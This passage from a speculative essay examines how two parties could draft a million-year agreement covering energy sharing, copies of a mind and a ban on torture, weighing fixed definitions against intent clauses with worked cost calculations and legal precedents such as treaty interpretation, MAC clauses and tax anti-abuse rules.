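Nobody could ask Mrs Buck what she would have wanted. The proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* is to store minds that could answer such questions for as long as an institution lasts. These might be digital copies of the founders, or AI systems that have spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. When a novel case came up, the institution would take these steps:

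1. It restarts several copies from their original state, so that none has had a chance to drift since the founding.
2. It tells them only what they need to know to judge the case.
3. It gives each copy a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies can advise on how to brief the others.
4. The copies compare their conclusions and discuss any differences.

Forethought treats a verdict as suspect if it contradicts something the founders stated clearly, or if it depends on the order in which a copy heard the arguments. The institution can also give a less-informed copy a fair summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning. If the less-informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, that also suggests drift.

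Comparing copies that consider the same arguments in different orders can reveal whether the verdict depends on the order. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, too many to try routinely if each trial takes a whole mind some time. But if 5 percent of the orders lead to the opposite verdict, there is only about a 0.6 percent chance that none of 100 copies given random orders would reach it. The comparison does not reveal a mistake that every copy inherited from the original.

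A stored mind could add a great deal to a written purpose. Forethought notes that we cannot find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates, because they did not record enough of their views. The judges in 2009 had to study old dictionaries and migration routes, but stored versions of the 1858 negotiators could have given an opinion on river cruises. They would also have applied their own aims to present facts, the reading that worked best for most of the cases about torture.

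Forethought gives several caveats. Somebody must first solve the alignment problem, and even then the right kind of AI may take time to develop. A restarted mind would need new facts to judge a changed world, and learning them could alter its values. Comparing copies would make verdicts less arbitrary, but perhaps not completely. If copies still disagree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic, and avoid the question from then on. Frequently resetting minds would also raise severe ethical problems if they were human, and perhaps if they were AI systems that can suffer.

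A bargain between two people adds difficulties. Forethought warns that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could conflict with each other. A stored Earl would have an interest in how Andy treats the copies of Earl. The parties could store both men and accept only verdicts they agreed on, but that would leave some cases undecided. The stored Earl might also count as one of the copies that Andy has promised to run. And if Andy's enforcer restarts a mind thousands of times to hear about possible atrocities, switching it off after each one, that mind may itself need protection under the ban it interprets.

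### When the parties shared no purpose

If the drafters had no purpose on some question, even a perfect interpreter cannot find one. In 1948, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour issues, adopted a convention that protects the freedom of workers and employers to organise. The text never mentions strikes. During the drafting, a questionnaire asked governments only about strikes by public officials. The Netherlands replied that the convention should not deal with strikes, and Norway wanted to keep strikes and the freedom to organise strictly separate.

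Workers' and employers' representatives later disagreed so strongly about whether the convention protected a right to strike that in 2012 an ILO committee discussed no cases of non-compliance. The ILO referred the question to the International Court of Justice in 2023. In its 2026 opinion, the Court concluded that the drafters' intention was unclear and that they had left the matter open. It still found that the convention protects the right to strike, reasoning that strikes fall within the ordinary meaning of "activities" and serve the convention's object and purpose. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the world unite and strike* reports four dissents.

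A significant majority of the member states had accepted that reading, but others had challenged it. The Court therefore used the majority's practice only as supporting evidence, not as proof of a shared understanding. The Court may have reached a good answer, but that answer could not have come from the drafters' intentions. If Earl and Andy sign a ban on torture without discussing brief pain, an enforcer that later rules on brief pain will be adding to their bargain. A drafting record that doesn't address the disputed point is a warning sign that an enforcer is doing this.

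Compromises cause trouble even when both parties know exactly what they want. Suppose Earl proposed that each man commit a fifth of his energy, Andy proposed a twentieth, and they settled on a tenth. Earl wanted as many copies as possible, and Andy wanted to keep as much energy as possible. Each chose a tenth only because the other would accept it. If Andy's energy supply then grew a thousandfold, an enforcer that followed Earl's purpose would raise the share, while one that followed Andy's would lower it.

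The 1858 treaty contained a compromise of this kind. The Court held that it balanced Nicaragua's sovereignty against Costa Rica's right of navigation and ranked neither above the other. Each country's reading favoured its own interest almost without limit. An enforcer can recognise a compromise when both parties' purposes are clear but support opposite readings of the term. It should then keep close to the wording, because that may be all the parties agreed on.

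A purpose can also be shared but too abstract to settle a dispute. The preamble to the 1858 treaty refers to the understanding and harmony that should exist between the two countries. The Court relied partly on the preamble to infer that people living on the Costa Rican bank could use the river for essential everyday needs, although the treaty expressly grants navigation only for commerce. Guillaume sympathised with the 450 or so people affected but called the reasoning "extremely weak". Nicaragua could equally have argued that harmony required Costa Rica to respect the limit to commerce. A purpose is probably too abstract if both sides can cite it for opposite results, or if nobody can name an act that it rules out.

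An enforcer may begin with a clear, shared purpose and still drift away from it. The earlier calculations gave each enforcer a drift rate, as though it went wrong all at once, but an enforcer could also drift in steps too small to notice. If each ruling allows 1 percent more pain than the one before, the limit after 100 rulings is 2.7 times the original. An enforcer in another star system, starting from the same text, might drift the other way. One sign of drift is that new rulings rely on recent rulings and hardly mention the founding records. Another is that a freshly restarted mind, given only the purpose and the latest case, finds the result surprising.

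### Fixed words also need an interpreter

Somebody has to interpret fixed definitions too, so these failures are not necessarily a reason to prefer them. Before the Court could consider "comercio", it had to decide whether "objetos" in the treaty meant articles or purposes, since the Spanish word can mean either. If Costa Rica could navigate only "with articles of trade", its boats could carry goods but not tourists.

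The Court read "objetos" as "purposes" because the rest of the sentence made little sense otherwise. Another article of the treaty also used "objetos" to mean "purposes", and an unratified treaty from the year before used a different phrase, "artículos de comercio", for goods. In 1887, both countries translated the disputed phrase into English as "for the purposes of commerce".

That was still easier than interpreting many intent clauses. Both meanings of "objetos" existed in 1858, and evidence from the period favoured one of them. An enforcer who must decide whether a new kind of mind can be tortured may find nothing relevant in the founding records. But the advantage of fixed words shrinks as their language falls out of use. Judges could still read the Spanish of 1858 after 151 years. After 500,000 years, an enforcer might need the same archives, and perhaps the same stored minds, to understand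 "a tenth of his usable energy" as to interpret an intent clause.

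## Combining both forms in one agreement and testing the draft

Earl and Andy don't have to write a whole term as a fixed definition or as an intent clause. They can let a definition decide ordinary cases and leave strange ones to judgment, or keep a term open and settle only the cases they are sure about. Lawyers use several such combinations, and each makes some things predictable and leaves others free to change:

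| Combination | What the parties can predict | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Presumptive rule, which applies unless someone shows that it defeats its purpose | Results in ordinary cases | Results where the definition has clearly failed |
| Rule with an anti-abuse standard | Results for anyone who isn't looking for gaps | The treatment of schemes that nobody foresaw |
| Standard with listed safe cases | Results in the listed cases | Everything else |
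| Open content with a fixed procedure | Who will decide, when, and on what evidence | The answer |
| Rule with scheduled review or expiry | Results until the next review | The whole definition, at set times |

### How much evidence an override should need

A presumptive rule is a fixed definition with an override. If Andy's energy account matches the definition of usable energy, the enforcer accepts it without asking what the definition was for. If someone presents strong enough evidence that the definition now defeats its purpose, the enforcer follows the purpose instead. The contract between Alcoa and Essex had no override, so Judge Teitelbaum in effect had to supply one.

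The drafter has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the enforcer can set aside a definition. The enforcer will set aside sound definitions if the requirement is too weak and keep broken ones if it is too strict.

Suppose people challenge the definition of usable energy 1,000 times over the million years. In 50 of these cases the definition no longer serves its purpose, and in the other 950 it is sound. Setting aside a sound definition does 1,000 units of harm, because people had relied on it, and keeping a broken one does 10,000.

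| Evidence required | Times the enforcer sets aside a sound definition | Times it keeps a broken one | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 190 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Clear | 19 | 5 | 69,000 |
| Nearly certain | 1 | 25 | 251,000 |

Requiring clear evidence works best here. Accepting weak evidence would let the enforcer catch 4 more broken definitions, but it would also set aside 171 more sound ones. In general, the enforcer should override a definition when the chance that it is broken exceeds *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*), where *A* is the harm from a wrongful override and *B* is the harm from a missed failure. With these figures, the threshold is about 9 percent.

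For the ban on torture, missing a failure might cause a loss of 1,000,000. Under the same formula, the enforcer should then override when the chance of failure is only 0.1 percent. The loss from mistakes would be about 1,200,000 with the weak requirement and about 5,000,000 with the clear one. The agreement therefore shouldn't use one threshold throughout.

The table keeps the number of challenges fixed, but an easy override attracts more of them. Suppose the weak requirement leads to a challenge over one energy account in 100. That makes 20,000 challenges, but still only 50 justified ones. At 500 each, the hearings cost 10,000,000. The enforcer also sets aside the sound definition 3,990 times, and its mistakes cost another 4,000,000. The total of 14,000,000 is more than the 13,000,000 the rule was supposed to save compared with a standard. Andy would also lose the rule's guidance, because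 he would have to predict the enforcer's judgment before every account. With the clear requirement and 1,000 challenges, hearings and mistakes together cost 569,000.

### Anti-abuse standards in tax law

An override for honest change need not depend on why a party acted. *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), by the legal scholar David Weisbach, explains why exact rules alone work badly against people who look for gaps. Rules usually give the right result for common transactions but often give the wrong one for rare transactions. These errors would matter little if the rare transactions stayed rare, since Kaplow's comparison suggests that a rule for something hardly anyone does isn't worth writing. But taxpayers choose their transactions, and once their advisers find an odd one that the rules tax too lightly, many will switch to it.

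A legislature that relies only on rules must write detailed provisions for transactions that people would carry out only to exploit the rules. Weisbach concludes that an anti-abuse standard can make the law simpler, because the rules then only have to cover what people do for ordinary reasons. This contradicts the common belief that rules are simpler than standards.

The US Treasury adopted a standard of this kind for partnerships at the end of 1994. The tax authority can recast a transaction if a principal purpose of using the partnership was to cut tax substantially in a way that conflicts with the intent of the partnership rules. The regulation includes worked examples of transactions that the authority can and cannot recast. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 is harder to apply. The arrangement must be one that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and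 the tax authority must get an opinion from an independent panel before it acts. The doubled wording protects a taxpayer if a reasonable person could defend the scheme, even if most people wouldn't.

An anti-abuse clause would let Andy's enforcer count energy from black holes if Andy had switched to them to reduce what he owed. But if he switched because black holes were the best source of energy, he wouldn't be abusing the agreement, and Earl would still lose. The energy term needs a purpose override for that case. Making the anti-abuse test depend on a scheme's result as well as Andy's motive also helps, because he can hide his motive.

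### A combination that courts have tested

Months often pass between the day a company agrees to buy another and the day it pays, and the target's business may collapse in the meantime. Most takeover agreements therefore let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change". A typical clause starts with a vague general test that covers any event that seriously harms the target's business. It then lists exceptions, such as a recession, a new law or a war. These events still count to the extent that they hurt the target much more than its competitors.

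In *Understanding MACs* (2005), Ronald Gilson and Alan Schwartz argue that the exceptions divide the risks sensibly. The seller runs the company until the sale is complete and should have a reason to run it well. The seller can't prevent a recession, so the buyer bears that risk.

In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), Albert Choi and George Triantis explain why the general test stays so vague when the parties could name a figure, such as a 20 percent fall in earnings. A figure is cheap to prove, but a seller can manipulate it, and it may be a poor measure of whether the company has lost lasting value. Under a vague test, a court can consider much more evidence. Choi and Triantis also think the expense of a trial deters buyers who merely regret the price, because they have weak cases and little to gain from suing, so those who do sue will mostly have strong cases. Specific exceptions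 complement the vague test by cheaply settling questions that the parties could answer at signing, such as who bears the risk of a war.

These clauses strongly affect deals. In *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics* (2013), David Denis and Antonio Macias found them in more than 90 percent of acquisition agreements. Material adverse events were the underlying cause of 69 percent of terminations and 80 percent of renegotiations, and the renegotiations changed the price by about 15 percent.

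Buyers seldom win in court, however. In 2001, a Delaware judge ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meatpacker IBP, although IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen 64 percent from a year before. The judge required a threat to the company's earnings over years, and one bad quarter was not enough. No Delaware court released a buyer from a merger on this ground until 2018, when one let the German company Fresenius out of its agreement to buy the drug maker Akorn. Akorn's revenue had fallen by a quarter in a year, and its operating profit had turned into a loss. This is a presumptive rule with a high threshold, since the buyer must complete the purchase unless it can show a drastic change.

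The COVID-19 pandemic tested the exceptions. A Korean investor had agreed to buy 15 luxury hotels in the United States for $5.8 billion, under a clause that didn't mention pandemics. A Delaware court held in 2020 that the exception for "calamities" covered the pandemic. The buyer still got out of the deal, because the seller had closed two of the hotels and cut back the others, breaking a separate promise to keep running them as it had in the past.

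An exception in one term may not protect a party under another. In Earl and Andy's draft, for example, the term on copies might require what the ban on torture forbids, because a faithful copy of Earl will sometimes feel grief, and perhaps terrible pain. The agreement needs to state which term prevails.

Takeover clauses are useful in large part because they prompt the parties to renegotiate, which Earl and Andy can't do. The legal scholar Tomer Stein argues that an open term lets the parties build trust and learn together as their relationship develops. Earl and Andy would lose that benefit at a distance of 2.5 million light-years. Stein also argues that contractual standards, unlike legal ones, don't gradually turn into rules. The takeover clause is at least a partial exception, because judges have applied the reading from the Tyson case to many other companies' contracts. Enforcers in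 Andromeda could draw only on their own earlier rulings.

Cheap AI hearings would also remove the filter that Choi and Triantis describe. Suppose a successful override is worth 5,000 to Andy, and a weak challenge has a 5 percent chance of success. The challenge is then worth 250 to him, so he will bring it if a hearing costs 50 but not if it costs 500. A deposit of 300, forfeited if the challenge fails, would restore the filter. It adds 285 to the expected cost of the weak challenge but only 30 to the cost of one with a 90 percent chance of success. Challenges under the ban on torture should require no deposit, because a mind that Andy is hurting may own nothing.

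### Safe cases and fixed procedures

Some questions about an open term have obvious answers at signing, and the parties can list them. In the earlier example of 100 ways to run minds, 30 of them harmful, Andy used 5 harmful methods under a faulty list and 9 under a standard he could predict 70 percent of the time.

Now suppose the parties list only the methods they are sure about and classify them correctly. They approve 40 of the harmless methods, forbid 20 of the harmful ones, and leave the other 40 to the standard, so Andy has to guess only about those. He uses 3 harmful methods and gives up 9 harmless ones, so the combination prevents more suffering than either form did alone.

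A reader may wrongly treat the list as complete. An enforcer might reason that because Earl and Andy forbade 20 methods by name, they meant to allow all others. The drafters can prevent most such misreadings by stating that the lists are only examples. They can also include a few very different examples so that nobody infers too narrow a pattern.

For questions with no obvious answer, the parties can at least settle how somebody will answer them. For an unfamiliar kind of mind, they might agree on these steps:

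1. Andy gives the design to his local enforcer before he runs it.
2. Five judges, each built to a different design, study it separately.
3. If at least four of them find that it won't suffer severely, Andy may run it. Otherwise he may not.
4. The enforcer publishes the decision, which then governs every later copy.

The four-vote requirement will by itself determine the outcome of many cases, because it makes refusal the default when the judges are unsure. The parties should choose that default as carefully as they word the ban.

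A different procedure suits disputes about amounts. When baseball players and their teams in the United States go to arbitration over salaries, each side names a figure and the arbitrators must choose one of the two. An extreme figure is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. If the agreement doesn't fix how much energy each copy of Earl should get, Andy and an advocate for Earl could each propose an amount, and the enforcer would have to choose one of them.

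### Trial periods, reviews and expiry

Parties who distrust a permanent text may accept a temporary one. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, an organisation that countries created to operate communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and after five years its members started to negotiate definitive ones, which came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the original terms were temporary.

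Before anyone leaves the solar system, Earl and Andy could similarly run a small version of the bargain for a few decades, with real accounts, a few copies of Earl and a working enforcer, and then write the permanent terms. They would learn which words cause disputes, and they could not learn that by waiting.

Once they have parted, each enforcer can still check its definitions on a schedule. Suppose that a check costs 500, an account falls due once a year, the definition breaks once in 10,000 years on average, and each account after a break loses 100. Frequent checks cost more, while rare checks leave a broken definition in place for longer. The total is lowest when the gap between checks is about

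√(2 × 500 × 10,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 316 years.

Checks and undetected breaks together then cost about 3.2 a year. If the enforcer notices a break at once, as assumed earlier, a rule is cheaper than a standard when each repair costs less than about 65,000. Paying for checks lowers that limit to about 33,000.

The agreement could instead make a definition expire unless the enforcer renews it. This guards against an enforcer that forgets to check, but the parties must decide what happens after expiry. If the whole term lapses, Andy gains by delaying the renewal. Letting only the definition expire is safer, because the enforcer then goes back to the stated purpose until it adopts new wording.

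### Who may amend the agreement, and which version governs

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal does not specify which "legitimate authorities" could change the enforcers' code or who should vote on it. The essay's notes cite a historical estimate that empires could hold together with message delays of up to about three months. According to the same notes, the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant settlements beyond the reach of any message. Andromeda will stay within reach because it is approaching us, but parties in more remote galaxies would lose even the slow contact that Earl and Andy have.

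Each galaxy therefore needs its own power to amend the agreement, with limits that depend on what is changing. The enforcer alone could revise how energy is measured. A change to what counts as Earl could require the consent of stored versions of both men. Nobody should be able to change the one-tenth share or the length of the bargain, since those are compromises with no underlying purpose to guide a revision. To guard against gradual drift, the enforcer should also compare each change with the text Earl and Andy signed, not only with the previous version.

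Within Andromeda, a revision still has to reach the other enforcers. The galaxy is roughly 150,000 light-years across, so a message from the centre takes about 75,000 years to reach the edge. The parties could delay every revision until all the enforcers have received it, so that they all switch at the same time. But if the definition breaks every 10,000 years on average, it would break about seven or eight more times before the repair took effect.

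Alternatively, each enforcer could apply a revision when it arrives. Different star systems would then have different versions for tens of thousands of years, and Andy could profit by keeping his machines where the news would arrive last. The delay matters less for energy accounts than for torture. A reasonable compromise is that the enforcer judges each act by the version it held at the time, and machines that move between systems stay under the stricter of the two versions.

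If enforcers at opposite edges of the galaxy each amend the same term, 150,000 years may also pass before either learns of the other's version. To avoid this, the agreement could let only one office in each galaxy make amendments, and require each revision to name the version it replaces. An enforcer that receives version 9 before version 8 would then know to wait for version 8. The parties would also need a rule for what to do if the office stops communicating.

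A forged revision would be the most valuable loophole in the agreement because it could remove any term. No signature is sure to stay secure for a million years, so each enforcer might also check important revisions with its own stored versions of Earl and Andy before applying them.

### What the *AI 2040* supplement leaves for later

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the world delays building it until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Its supplement on space governance covers how to choose and revise a code for all of space. According to Forethought, the supplement discusses both market and democratic ways to decide which acts are harmful enough to prevent everywhere.

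A critical response on LessWrong, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, describes two proposals from the supplement for slowing decisions. One would distribute 10 percent of the resources of space now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. The other would make people wait before selling their shares. The response favours allocation in stages, partly because people can correct the mistakes of one round before the next begins. Earl and Andy could also commit their energy in stages, starting with a hundredth and moving to the full tenth only after the enforcer has reviewed some early accounts.

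The scenario includes bans on slavery and torture, but the supplement doesn't try to define them completely. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, it suggests that finding the exact bounds may take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). One open question is what makes an experience bad for the mind that has it.

This approach starts with a standard and turns it into a rule later, with an AI system doing most of the research. It could work well if the AI is good enough at philosophy. One of the scenario's authors says in the same discussion that AI systems might be able to solve nearly all such problems, and that using them this way is basically the right move. But the author accepts that making them this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The scenario depends on a long period of roughly human-level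 AI, which would give many people time to make progress.

This reflection, like any other delay in writing a definition, should end before the probes leave, or the two galaxies may adopt different definitions of torture. Forethought accepts that its own proposal might require delaying the probes until people have thought enough about the code. Any agreement that postpones a definition also needs something to apply in the meantime. For torture, a short list of acts that nobody doubts are torture would be enough.

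### A draft of the bargain

Assume that Earl wants to go on living as himself, and that he and Andy can still negotiate. They might write their four terms like this:

1. Earl will run matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Andy will run minds that continue Earl's life as Earl would wish. A mind that matches the scan made at signing, and lives in conditions on the approved list, always counts. The enforcer decides about any other mind after consulting the stored Earl, and about new kinds of hedonium after consulting the stored Andy.
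2. Each man will spend on this a tenth of the energy that his machines give off as heat, whatever its source. The enforcer may use another measure only on clear evidence that this one no longer reflects the energy he controls, or that he has arranged his affairs to avoid it.
3. Neither man will permit any mind to suffer severely. The listed acts are always forbidden. Nobody may run an unfamiliar kind of mind until the enforcer has approved it. Later rulings may add to the list but not remove anything from it. This term prevails over the others.
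4. Each man's duties begin when his local enforcer switches on and last for 3.15576 × 10¹³ seconds, by clocks kept beside his machines.

| Term | Form | Reason | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and hedonium | Standard with listed safe cases | Exact matches are easy to recognise, but nobody can say in advance how much Earl may change | The stored Earl may favour the copies over what Earl agreed to |
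| A tenth of energy | Presumptive rule with an anti-abuse standard | Accounts are frequent, and a broad measure should break less often than a list of sources | Energy that Andy stores or sends away doesn't appear as heat |
| No torture | Intent clause with a list of banned acts and approval in advance | Missing a new form of suffering would cost far more than any number of hearings | A powerful enforcer could use the term to control almost anything |
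| One million years | Fixed definition with no override | Physics supplies an exact unit, and an override would only create doubt about the end | Protection stops abruptly when the time runs out |

The energy term depends most on the estimates. If the heat measure broke every 1,000 years and each repair took many resources, there would be too few accounts between breaks to justify a definition, and an intent clause would take fewer resources overall. The torture term would stay the same over a wide range of estimates, because the harm from a missed case is much larger than the other burdens.

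### Asking independent readers

The parties can find many faults in the draft before they sign by asking people and AI systems who didn't help write it to apply it to invented cases. Most of the cases should be borderline, since everyone will agree about the easy ones. The testers might have to decide whether a copy of Earl who has lost all his memories still counts, or whether a mind suffers severely if it feels agony for a thousandth of a second.

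Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose that two readers agree on 90 percent of the cases about torture, but each of them finds no breach in 85 percent. If they had answered independently at those rates, they would still have agreed on 74.5 percent (0.85² + 0.15²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance:

(0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

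A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.61 leaves plenty of room for dispute.

Earl and Andy should each answer the same cases before seeing anyone else's answers. If the readers agree with each other but not with the two men, the wording is clear but doesn't express what the men meant. If the two men disagree with each other, they have no shared purpose on that point and have to bargain over it before a drafter can help.

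The drafters shouldn't see all the cases, or they will adjust the wording to fit them. For example, 300 could be held back for a final test. Even if the readers agreed on all 300, the true rate of disagreement on similar cases could still be as high as about 1 percent. The readers also need to be independent, so a hundred copies of one language model would not qualify.

### Paying people to find loopholes

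Ordinary readers try to apply a draft honestly, so the parties should also pay people to look for loopholes in it. Software companies reward outsiders who report security flaws, and Earl could offer a similar reward for any plan that follows the wording but still cheats him.

The draft above has several such gaps. Andy could give his machines to a friend, so their heat would no longer come from "his" machines. He could run the copies so slowly that each lives through only one week in a million years. He could persuade the stored Earl to approve edits that leave the copies content with almost nothing. A participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion thought that brainwashing would be harder to ban than torture. After the million years, Andy could delete or torture the copies.

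Earl and Andy can fix most of these problems. The duties should bind whoever controls the machines, and the approved conditions should set a minimum speed. Nobody should be able to edit a copy, or the stored Earl, without the consent of an unedited version. The ban on torture should outlast the rest of the agreement, and it should have no end date if Andy will accept that.

Two teams working separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many loopholes remain. Suppose one team finds 40 loopholes, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all the loopholes, there are about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6). Together the teams found 46 different loopholes, so about 4 remain. This estimate will be too low if both teams found the easy loopholes and missed the same hard ones, which is likely if they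 use the same AI model. It also leaves out every loophole that depends on a later discovery.

### Imagining the same wording centuries ago

The parties can ask how each term would have worked if someone had signed it several hundred years ago. This gives some evidence of how well the terms would work after later discoveries.

In 1700, two people who wanted to share their energy might have promised a tenth of the power of their watermills, windmills, horses and labourers. That list would have missed steam engines, oil and nuclear reactors. They could not have promised a tenth of their "energy", because scientists gave the word its modern meaning only in the nineteenth century. A promise based on a measurement would have lasted better. In the early 1780s, the French scientists Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured heat by the amount of ice it melted. Many chemists then thought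 heat was a fluid called caloric. Physicists later abandoned that theory, but melting ice still measures heat. This partly supports basing the second term on heat rather than a list of sources.

The ban on torture resembles the US constitution's 1791 ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". Congress had prescribed up to 39 lashes for theft the year before, so if its members had listed the banned punishments, they would probably have left out whipping. The open wording let a federal appeals court rule in 1968 that prison officials could not whip prisoners. But that ruling came 177 years after the ban, and judges with harsher views could have interpreted the same words to allow harsher punishments. The draft's one-way list guards against that for the acts it lists, but not for cruelties that nobody has yet thought to list.

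Even an agreement's length can become unclear if the calendar changes. When Britain dropped 11 days from its calendar in September 1752, Parliament had to provide that rents and debts would still fall due after the same number of actual days. A term measured in seconds would not have needed that provision.

Hindsight makes this test too easy, because anyone who writes a clause for 1700 today already knows about steam engines. A language model trained only on texts from before 1800 could write the clauses without knowing what came later, and other readers could then apply them to everything since. The test is still better at exposing bad wording than at confirming good wording. A definition with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking each year has a 97 percent chance of surviving any given 300 years, but practically no chance of lasting a million.
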